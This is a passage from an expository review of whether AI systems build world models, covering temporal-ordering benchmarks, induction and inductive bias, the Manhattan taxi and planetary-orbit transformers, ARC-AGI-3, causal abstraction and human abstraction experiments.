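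A further test asked GPT-4.1 whether several presidents had all been alive at the same time, which requires comparing intervals. When the right answer was always yes, the model was right for 87 to 91 per cent of pairs, 77 to 80 per cent of groups of three, and 62 to 66 per cent of groups of four. Errors in comparing pairs could explain this decline, although Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman interpret it as a growing inability to handle several timelines at once. Four lifetimes share a moment whenever every two of them overlap, so a model that checked the six pairs separately, with a one-in-ten chance of error on each, would do no better on groups of four.

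### Building a timeline from a story

The events in those lists can mostly be ordered by their dates. In ordinary stories, writers mostly place events relative to one another, and a model cannot have memorised the order of events in an unpublished story. Sakhawat and colleagues wrote 360 such narratives themselves, many of them about everyday life in Bangladesh. Only 22 mention a year or a day of a month. The median passage has 241 words and 17 events, and they labelled every pair of events with one of Allen's 13 temporal relations.

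Five language models each had to return the whole network as a grid, with one relation for every ordered pair of events. Each pair appears twice, once in each direction, so the grid also shows whether a model's two answers are consistent (if A is "before" B, B must be "after" A). The main measure is macro-F1. The F1 score for a relation combines how often the model was right when it gave that relation with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average over all 13 relations, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. This matters because 61 per cent of the scored pairs are "before", and a program that always answered "before" would beat every model on plain accuracy.

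| System | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Usable cells | Accuracy on usable cells | Complete timelines that are possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.452 | 60% | 0.753 | 212 of 242 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.350 | 48% | 0.728 | 138 of 222 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.328 | 58% | 0.569 | 68 of 207 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.202 | 35% | 0.585 | 19 of 114 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.001 | 2% | 0.049 | 1 of 4 |
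| Always "before" | 0.058 | 0.607 | 100% | 0.607 | all, by construction |

Several of these models are light versions, judging by names such as "Flash" and "Flash-Lite". They are not the strongest models available in October 2026, so the scores don't show what the best systems can do.

These scores also understate what the five models can do, because most of the lost marks came from malformed output. If a row had one symbol too many or too few, it no longer lined up with its columns, and the scoring rules that Sakhawat and colleagues had fixed in advance discarded all of it. The scores therefore depended partly on counting symbols in a long row, which is a different skill from knowing the order of events. DeepSeek got the length wrong in 18 per cent of its rows, usually by a single symbol. With a more forgiving parser, its usable cells rose from 60 to 84 per cent, its macro-F1 rose to 0.301,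 and its accuracy matched that of always answering "before".

The models also made real mistakes about time. They did best on "before", "after" and containment, but none scored above 0.07 on "overlaps" or its converse. Those two relations cover cases like the flood that was still rising when the power failed. They make up only 2.5 per cent of the pairs, so the estimates are rough.

The models also did poorly on flashbacks, which describe a later event before an earlier one, as in "The alarm woke her at two. The pump had stopped an hour earlier." DeepSeek answered about 92 per cent of before-or-after questions correctly when either the story or the accompanying list of events presented the earlier event first, but only 74 per cent when both presented the later one first. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy dropped to 71 per cent in the latter case. Gemini's accuracy fell sharply whenever the list was out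 of order, even if the story was in order. The models apparently treated the order of presentation as the order of events, which works well in most stories.

Checking answers for consistency with Allen's algebra does not require knowing the right ones, but it did little to catch such errors. DeepSeek's answers for A relative to B and for B relative to A conflicted in only 0.3 per cent of pairs, and most of its complete timelines were possible, yet it was wrong in a quarter of the cells it answered. When Sakhawat and colleagues used a solver to turn each model's answers into a consistent timeline, accuracy on answered cells changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for DeepSeek and at most 2.5 for any of the four main models. The solver helped more by filling in blanks, but writing "before" in every blank helped even more. Consistency does not ensure accuracy, because a program that always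 answers "before" produces a perfectly consistent timeline by placing the events in the order they are listed, regardless of what happens in the story.

The models made few errors by failing to combine facts. At most 4.4 per cent of the mistakes about pairs two or more sentences apart occurred when the model had given two correct relations that implied the right answer. The models mostly misread the text, and a consistency check cannot recover information they never extracted.

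The algebra caught mistakes by people. In 32 of the 360 narratives, the researchers' own labels described an impossible timeline, always because they had labelled A as meeting B, B as meeting C and A as meeting C. If A ends when B starts, and B takes any time at all, A must end before C starts. Sakhawat and colleagues get the same ranking of models without these narratives. They ran each model only once and did not test other people on the task, so the scores don't show how far the models fall short of human readers.

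### Pictures out of order

Testing models with pictures removes most of the verbal clues. In *Burn After Reading*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on TempVS, a benchmark of 2,085 image sequences from cartoons, films and photo albums. In one task, the models had to judge whether a sentence such as "Fred stood in the doorway before he emptied the bag" matched the order of the pictures. The best model was right 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an average of 82.5 per cent for people. In another task, the models had to choose the correct order of shuffled images from five options. The best score was 53.8 per cent, compared with about 78 per cent for people.

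When Song and colleagues counted only cases in which the best model had matched each event to its picture, its score on the sentence task rose only from 60.3 to 62.1 per cent, so seeing what was in the pictures was not the main obstacle. The five strongest models also did better with "before" than with "after", and better with "then" than with "earlier". "Before" and "then" let a sentence mention events in the order they happened. The flashback errors follow the same pattern.

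The 2025 scores are out of date for the leading systems, but small models still had trouble in 2026. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) swapped two neighbouring frames in short sequences of colliding objects, traffic and competitive diving, and asked five small open-weight models whether anything was out of order. The best result on any of the four datasets was 57.4 per cent, where guessing would score 50. When they replaced a frame with random noise instead, the models detected it in up to 99.6 per cent of cases, so the models were taking in the images. People detected the swaps 75 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas did not test the leading closed models, so their results can't be used to judge how those would do.

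### From right answers to an internal timeline

A model can put events in the right order without representing when they happened. It can recite a memorised list, as GPT-4.1 seems to have done with the presidents, or repeat the order in which a story mentions events. It can also recall each date separately and sort the dates while writing out its reasoning, which is reliable but produces a timeline only in the written text.

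Finer-grained answers have the same problem. *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference* (Zhang and Rayz, 2025) asked four models to rate how close an event was to a "now" that moved along a timeline. The ratings peaked at the present and fell over about 50 years in either direction, much as they might for a person with a sense of past and future. But the passages contained dates, so a model could produce a similar curve by subtracting one year from another.

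Wrong answers are also ambiguous. GPT-4.1 had the years for every event it misplaced, and DeepSeek's errors could come from a coherent but inaccurate timeline based on a misreading of the story.

Harder tests can rule out these shortcuts. A model cannot rely on memorised lists if the stories are new, on the order of telling if there are flashbacks, or on lining events up in a row if the events overlap. If a model passed all of these tests, it would be difficult to explain its success without something that worked like a timeline. Behaviour alone cannot show whether that timeline was inside the network. By Li and colleagues' standard, it would be inside only if a simple function could recover the time of each event from the network's internal activity but not directly from the text. None of the ordering experiments described here looked for such a function.

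Where a system keeps its timeline may not affect how well it acts, as long as it uses the timeline. But a person can check the system more easily if the timeline is visible, for example as an event log or a written list of what happened when. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed users its reasoning, while GPT-5, which was just as accurate on the presidents task, did not.

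## How does a system get from particular events to general rules?

An event log covers only past nights, even if its events are in the right order. To predict what will happen on the next night, the householder or her software must use induction to find a rule that also applies to nights outside the log, such as "the alarm sounds whenever the water reaches 20 centimetres".

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that past observations can never guarantee a rule about the future. We expect the alarm to behave tomorrow as it did yesterday because we assume the future will resemble the past. Our only evidence for this assumption is that it has held so far, and that counts as evidence only if we already accept the assumption. Hume thought people generalise out of habit and could not stop if they tried.

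Even if the world is regular, many rules fit any finite set of observations. Philosophers call this underdetermination. For example, every night in the log so far fits the rule "The alarm sounds at 20 centimetres", but also fits the odder rule "The alarm sounds at 20 centimetres until the end of this year and at 40 after that".

### Where is the mark on the wall?

Suppose a program has to work out the alarm's threshold from five nights of observations. The alarm was silent when the water peaked at 12 and 18 centimetres, and it sounded at 23, 31 and 40. The program assumes that the alarm sounds whenever the water reaches T centimetres, where T is a whole number from 1 to 50. At first, it gives each value of T a probability of 1/50.

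The silence at 18 rules out every threshold up to 18, and the alarm at 23 rules out every threshold above 23. That leaves 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23, each now with a probability of 1/5. If the water rises to 21 centimetres tonight, the probability that the alarm will sound is 3/5, because it will sound if T is 19, 20 or 21.

This answer depends on the program's starting assumptions as well as on the five nights. If the program had started with each multiple of 10 ten times as probable as any other value, on the assumption that installers like round numbers, the same nights would give 12/14, or about 86 per cent.

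The program could also drop the threshold and treat every possible list of alarm-triggering levels as equally probable. There are 2⁵⁰ such lists, and the five nights of observations determine only five entries in each. The alarm sounds at 21 centimetres in half of the remaining lists, so the probability is 1/2. It is also 1/2 at 41 centimetres, although the alarm sounded at 40. However many levels the program observed, it would learn nothing about the others. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible rules.

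A system that generalises must therefore favour some rules over others before it has any data, a preference called its inductive bias. A person chose the program's bias by specifying thresholds and their starting probabilities. A neural network's bias results from its design, its training method and whatever it has already learned, without anyone specifying the bias directly.

More data helps only if it distinguishes between the remaining rules. A hundred more nights with the water below 18 or above 23 centimetres would leave the same five possible thresholds, but a single night at 21 would leave two or three. If the alarm responded to something other than the water level, no number of nights would reveal that the program was tracking the wrong variable.

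### Right predictions from the wrong rule

If the water never peaks between 18 and 23 centimetres, all five thresholds give perfect forecasts, even though at least four of them are wrong. So accuracy under familiar conditions can't show which rule a system has learned. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that seemed highly skilled at Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. When researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels, the network's performance plummeted. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels rather than the general idea of hitting a ball with a paddle.

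A program can even do well on a test for world models without having learned anything. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into the seven columns of a grid 1,000 rows high until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. It would get a nearly perfect score on a test of whether its next move is legal, which was a common way to look for world models at the time.

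Vafa and colleagues therefore used two tests that compare longer sequences of moves. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same situation and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different situations and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

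### Learning Manhattan from taxi rides

Their main test case was Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote out routes as lists of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far, without a map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with randomly altered distances, and a third from 91 million random walks.

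By the usual measures, all three did very well. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and the first model found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new journeys. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Current intersection readable from the network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
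| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Compression is the share of cases in which the model treated two routes to the same place alike. Distinction precision is the share of the model's distinctions that were real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model made.

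In the detour test, which Quanta Magazine described as blocking streets, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. With a one per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half its turns were random detours, but only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers forced it to take its lowest-ranked turn at three steps out of four.

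Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was not just making occasional mistakes while following a correct map.

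Similar problems appeared in other domains. A model trained on championship matches of the board game Othello failed both tests, although one trained on synthetic games passed. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. The language models tested are now two or more generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

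Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map inside the random-walk model. They could decode 99.6 per cent of the intersections from the network's activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. To check that the model used this information, they edited its activity to encode a position next to the destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's next move then reached the destination in at least one case. The evidence for streets was somewhat weaker. When they activated the pattern for one intersection and fed in a legal turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6 per cent of streets.

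Beckmann and colleagues found that the model made illegal turns because it stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When a ride has gone on for a long time and the destination is still far off, which was very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the patterns for other intersections interfere with it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at a different intersection. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

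This also undermines the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had correctly located the taxi at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came from difficult continuations. The control with random errors doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that loses track of the taxi's position on long rides will make systematic errors.

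The model appears to have learned most of the right map but to have trouble tracking its position on it. Either a wrong map or poor tracking could produce wrong directions, but fixing the model requires knowing which fault it has. The finding does not show that the models trained on shortest paths also learned the right map, and they did far worse on the behavioural tests. Their training data may also have been less informative, since shortest routes include no examples of what happens after a wrong turn.

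Other researchers have tried to get models to learn more coherent maps by changing the training method. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item in the sequence. They prove that if it learns both perfectly, its present state must contain everything from the past that helps predict the future. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same corner produce the same state, but they report that the representation does become more compact in practice. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several turns ahead improves compression scores on the shortest-path taxi data.

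### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

One way to find out a model's inductive bias is to give it a little new data and see how it generalises. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to many other problems:

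F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million sequences from simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. They then made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and trained a copy of the model on each. If the model had organised what it learned around those quantities, it should have given similar answers for solar systems in similar states. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

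The researchers also trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour program the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

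This comparison is partly unfair, because a light planet's motion around a heavy sun depends very little on the planet's mass. A model that receives only positions therefore can't work out the force on the planet, even if it has learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two known force values from each test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion is more informative, and still got a nonsensical law, so the missing information about mass doesn't fully explain their result.

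A small further test gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path and ten of 450 force values, without identifying the values as forces. Most of their estimates for the other 440 values were poor.

These models may have learned a coarser rule than the one that generated their data. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model stores intersections as similar patterns when they have the same legal turns. Training a model only to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish between such boards or intersections.

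A model with a low score for inductive bias may still have learned something useful. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843. Yet when both learned to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the one already trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent.

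In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These changes gave accurate predictions in simplified solar systems.

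The rule the network learned depended on how many past positions it received. When it received the last 100, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The same design could therefore learn something like Kepler's account, based on the ellipse, or something like Newton's, based on the force.

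The second result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² × acceleration

and in these simulations the acceleration stands in for the force. A network that receives only two positions has little else to calculate. Liu and colleagues chose two because they already knew that Newton's law requires no more, so they supplied much of the inductive bias themselves.

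Giving the models more of the past also made their predictions more accurate, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who chose the most accurate model would therefore have chosen the one that represented gravity less precisely. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of forces would work in situations very unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

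### Rules written in words

In these experiments, researchers had to infer the induced rule from a network's outputs or internal activity. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, designed a system that writes its rules in English. It has three parts, which take turns:

1. The Experimenter acts in the environment and records what happens.
2. The Scientist, a language model, reads the records and proposes a revised set of rules.
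3. The Statistician, also a language model, receives the rules together with a state and an action, and gives the probability of each recorded outcome.

The system always keeps the new rules if they make the recorded outcomes more probable. If the new rules make those outcomes less probable, the system keeps them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old, so that the search doesn't get stuck. This process changes the text of the rules but not the language models.

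Levy and colleagues tested the system in a text-based game in which water makes seeds grow, one grown plant makes a small baby herbivore grow, and two make a large one grow. They ran it for 400 rounds, with 150 recorded events and five proposed revisions per round. The scores below summarise how much better the language model predicted events with the rules than without them over the whole run. Higher is better.

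| How the Experimenter chose its actions | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Hard-coded, with the same mix of events as the test | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Hard-coded, from easy events to hard ones | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Learned, with a reward for surprising outcomes | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learned, with a reward for outcomes whose predictions changed | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

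The choice of experiments mattered a lot, as it did with the alarm threshold. Random actions mostly produced uninformative events, such as walking onto an object. Looking for surprises worked nearly as well as following a hand-written curriculum, but the agent needed 3,600 events per round to learn how to look for them, 24 times as many as the Scientist received.

A person can read WorldLLM's rules and disagree with them, which isn't possible with the taxi model's weights. But the system selects rules that improve the Statistician's predictions, so it could keep a false or irrelevant rule that happened to help. All sets of rules start with equal probability, so the system's inductive bias comes mainly from what the Scientist tends to propose. A language model can already draw on plenty of text about watering seeds and feeding animals, so a game in which water killed plants would be a harder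 test of induction.

### Do generative models ever induce the rules?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) that the failures come from the whole approach. He defines a world model as a stable internal representation of some set of things, which the system keeps up to date, such as a chess program's record of which piece is on which square. He argues that language models have no such representation and says "they never induce proper worlds of anything".

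Marcus's main evidence is chess. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then make that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves within four and six moves. Marcus argues that the models do well in the opening by imitating recorded games, and do worse later because they have no representation of the board. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus wrote that the problems he had pointed out remained.

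These examples show that the models were unreliable, but a player can make an illegal move either by not knowing the rule or by knowing it and losing track of the pieces. The taxi model's errors were mostly of the second kind. That model is also a counterexample to Marcus's claim that nobody had systematically derived a world model from a generative system, except possibly in Othello. The evidence appeared after his essay, though, and comes from a network trained on one city, not a general chatbot. His definition of a world model also counts against these networks, because it requires a stable representation and the taxi model's record of its position is not stable on long rides.

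ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, tests induction more directly. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A system has to act to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on harder levels. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so trying moves at random scores badly. Because the games are new, the system can't rely on recorded games as it can in a chess opening.

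The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, which fitted Marcus's view well. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation treats this as the like-for-like figure. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The gap suggests that some of Astra's errors on the standard harness came from losing track of information rather than from failing to work out the rules.

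A system probably could not do this well on unfamiliar games without inducing at least some of their rules, so it is no longer safe to say that generative models "never" induce rules. Marcus could still reply that small games with fixed rules are much simpler than the world, and that a high score is not the same as the reliability he asks for.

A high score still doesn't show which rules a system induced. The benchmark records moves, and several rules can produce the same moves, just as five thresholds fit the same five nights. If the system keeps written notes about a game, a person can read them, but would also have to change a note and check that the play changes with it. If the rules are only in the network's activity, researchers would have to look for them there. Beckmann and colleagues could do this for Manhattan because they had a street map to compare with. Liu and colleagues point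 out that such methods require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for.

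## At what level of detail must the world be described?

A rule such as "the alarm sounds whenever the water reaches 20 centimetres" reduces the water to one number and ignores the ripples, the puddles and the temperature. Every usable model leaves out details. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, and nobody can measure them all (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*). Even with perfect instruments, a model that treated every detail as relevant could not learn from experience, because no two nights in the cellar are exactly alike. To use last Tuesday's flood to predict tonight's, a system has to treat the two nights as the same in some respects and ignore their other differences.

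A good abstraction, or coarse description, must keep what matters for prediction, and interventions on its variables must have definite effects. An abstraction can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

### When two states can count as one

For prediction, two detailed states can share a coarse description if the difference between them doesn't affect what comes next. Let φ(s) be the coarse description of state s. It is safe to merge states s₁ and s₂ if, for every action a and every coarse state c,

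P(φ(s′) = c | s₁, a) = P(φ(s′) = c | s₂, a)

Whatever the agent does, its probability of moving to any given coarse state is the same from s₁ as from s₂. Reinforcement-learning researchers call merging states in this way "state abstraction".

Suppose the coarse description of the cellar contains only the water level and whether the pump is on. Two moments that differ only in their ripples meet the condition. But if a rag is drifting towards the pump's inlet at one moment and not at the other, the pump will soon clog in the first case and the water will rise faster. The model then needs another variable.

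### Two rooms and one total

Suppose the cellar has two rooms, A and B, and the householder keeps boxes of papers in room A. The water damages them only if room A holds more than 60 litres. Room A has always received 80 per cent of the rainwater. It therefore holds more than 60 litres exactly when the whole cellar holds more than 75, so a model that records only the total predicts the damage perfectly.

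Suppose someone sets the total to 100 litres. The water ruins the boxes if 80 litres are in A and 20 in B, but the boxes stay dry if 20 are in A and 80 in B. Setting the total to 100 litres has no definite effect on the boxes, so total water is not a sound causal variable for damage. The householder could save her papers by moving 30 litres from A to B, but a model that records only the total would predict that this makes no difference.

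Medical researchers once had the same problem with cholesterol. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used the case in 2004 to show how a badly chosen variable can mislead, and Rubenstein and colleagues retell it. Researchers thought total cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease, so they put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the scientific consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cited in 2017, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so two diets could raise the total equally and have opposite effects. Even if HDL weren't protective, the total would be ambiguous as long as the two kinds had different effects.

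Adding variables together is sometimes safe. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can replace a group of causes and a group of effects if the relationships are linear and every cause has the same combined influence on the effects. Suppose each litre of water in room A adds one unit of damp to the kitchen above and two to the hall, while each litre in room B adds two to the kitchen and one to the hall. Every litre then adds three units to the house, whichever room it is in.

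| Room A | Room B | Damp in kitchen | Damp in hall | Combined damp | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 litres | 20 litres | 120 | 180 | 300 | Ruined |
| 20 litres | 80 litres | 180 | 120 | 300 | Dry |

Whether an abstraction is good depends on which effects it has to predict. Total water is a sound causal variable for the combined damp, but not for the damp in the kitchen or the damage to the boxes.

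### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this requirement into a general condition on pairs of causal models, one detailed (L) and one coarse (H). A map τ converts each detailed state into a coarse one, and a map ω matches each detailed intervention i with a coarse one. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention,

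τ(P_L(· | do(i))) = P_H(· | do(ω(i)))

where do(i) means that someone carries out intervention i from outside. On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise what happens. On the right, we summarise the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes that must end up at the same place.

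In the two-room cellar, interventions that produce the same total can have different effects. Putting 80 litres in room A and 20 in room B makes the probability of damage 1, and reversing the amounts makes it 0. The coarse model represents both interventions as "set the total to 100", so it gives them the same probability of damage, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

The result depends on which interventions are allowed. If water came in only as rain and nobody could move it between the rooms, the total would meet the condition. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can air either or both of two advertisements. Three group totals can replace the 99 votes if the advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way and are the only thing anyone can change. If someone could also change one particular person's vote, it would be unclear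 how to represent that as an intervention on the group totals. An abstraction that works for an agent today may therefore fail once the agent, or someone else, can do something new.

Beckers and Halpern consider exact transformation too permissive, partly because it compares only probabilities. Suppose a light over the cellar stairs has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one always changes the light. If someone leaves the bottom switch up or down at random, the light is on with probability 1/2 whether the top switch is up or down. A model in which the top switch isn't connected to anything gives the same probabilities, so it would count as an exact transformation even though flipping that switch always changes the real light. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) also describes a case where the condition holds although a causal link has disappeared from the coarse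 model.

Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions require the two routes to agree for each setting of the disturbances, not just on average. In these definitions, τ also determines how interventions are matched, so a modeller can't choose a convenient matching. The version Beckers and Halpern expect to be most useful divides the detailed variables into groups and turns each group into one coarse variable. Few real abstractions will meet such conditions exactly. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends Beckers and Halpern's definitions to allow some error.

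### What people keep and what they forget

People also have to choose a level of detail, because nobody can keep track of everything in a scene. Kinney and Lombrozo found that people prefer simpler causal explanations as long as these keep the information they need for a decision. But their participants judged descriptions written by the experimenters. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) investigated which details people keep when they learn from experience, in three experiments with 1,080 people recruited online.

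In the first, 482 people learned which blocks switched on a machine. The blocks were black or white, and either cubes or cylinders. In most conditions only one feature mattered, so cubes of either colour might work while cylinders never did. After 16 rounds, the researchers unexpectedly asked people which block they had just seen. Only 45 per cent chose correctly, while 30 per cent chose a block that matched only on the feature that mattered. People who had seen only two rounds, too few to learn the rule, remembered the last block better, choosing correctly 57 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the block.

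This is modest evidence that people discard what they don't need. People who saw 16 rounds also had more earlier blocks to confuse with the last one, and they were significantly more likely to forget the irrelevant feature than the relevant one only if they had received no feedback on the last round (p = 0.01, compared with 0.06 with feedback).

The next experiment, with 359 people, is more convincing. Participants watched a cube slide down a ramp and stop at one of four positions, with a finish line between positions 2 and 3. They had to predict whether it would cross the line. They needed only one colour to predict this, for example the cube's, but the exact stopping position depended on the colours of both the cube and the ramp. Shin and colleagues then asked exactly where each cube would stop. People usually knew the correct side of the line but were right about the position only 52 to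 64 per cent of the time. When the correct position was next to the line, an estimated 90 per cent of their confusions were with the neighbouring position on the same side, not the one across the line.

Another group saw essentially the same clips with the finish line between positions 3 and 4. These people were more likely to confuse position 2 with 3 than with 1, the reverse of the earlier pattern. They remembered the same movements differently because they had a different question to answer.

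The researchers expected people to need many rounds to develop this bias, but it appeared after only four. They also predicted that people in the group with the moved line would confuse position 3 with 2 more often than with 4, but the estimate was 59 per cent, too close to 50 to be conclusive.

People could have made all these errors by learning simple associations, such as "red cubes cross the line". In the third experiment, 239 people therefore saw only pictures of the cube before and after it moved. For half, the ramp sloped down towards the finish line, so the cube could have slid. For the others, the ramp faced the other way, so something must have pushed the cube up it. Both groups learned to predict the result about equally well, reaching roughly 80 per cent accuracy by the end.

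The two groups had been equally accurate under familiar conditions, but their predictions differed when the researchers turned the ramp round, revealing different ideas about what moved the cubes. Of the 120 people who had seen the downhill version, 95 consistently predicted that cubes would slide down the ramp whichever way it faced. Of the 119 who had seen the uphill version, 45 answered as if the ramp itself threw cubes upwards, 27 as if someone pushed them towards the finish line, and seven as if they slid. The other 40 fit none of these patterns.

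Shin and colleagues compared a model that chooses between these three causal stories with one that associates features with outcomes. Both fitted the answers well, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.96, but only the causal model reproduced the difference between the groups. This comparison is not decisive, because the rival model had no feature for a ramp that faced an unfamiliar way, so its predictions could not become less certain in those trials. The individual answers are better evidence. People who were just unsure would often have sent the cubes left in one unfamiliar trial and right in the other, but 72 of the 119 participants stuck to either the throwing or the pushing story throughout.

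Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows the drawbacks of abstraction more clearly than its benefits. They did not test whether ignoring details helped anyone learn faster or transfer what they had learned.

### Would different learners choose the same concepts?

If the right level of detail depends on the goal, an AI system could divide up the world in ways that people wouldn't recognise. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more optimistic. It holds that different learners, including people and AI systems, converge on roughly the same coarse concepts because of how the world works. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. For example, the motion of each water molecule in a flooded cellar has no noticeable effect on the house next door, but the water level might. Any system that needs to predict distant effects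 should therefore end up with a similar short summary, however it is designed. If the hypothesis is right, an AI system's world model should contain many concepts familiar to people.

There is some evidence for this. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) reports that researchers could recover the state of the board from the internal activity of a network trained on Othello moves, and that others found similar evidence for chess. The taxi and planetary networks also represented familiar things, such as intersections and ellipses. However, researchers found all these concepts by looking for them, so they would have missed any unfamiliar ones. The paper also cites research suggesting that such networks contain collections of rules of thumb rather than clean, human-like models.

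Other results suggest that a learner's concepts depend on its task and its data. The planetary networks represented different things best depending on how many past positions they received, and the Othello networks tended not to distinguish between boards that allowed the same moves. People also remembered the sliding cubes differently when the finish line was in a different place.

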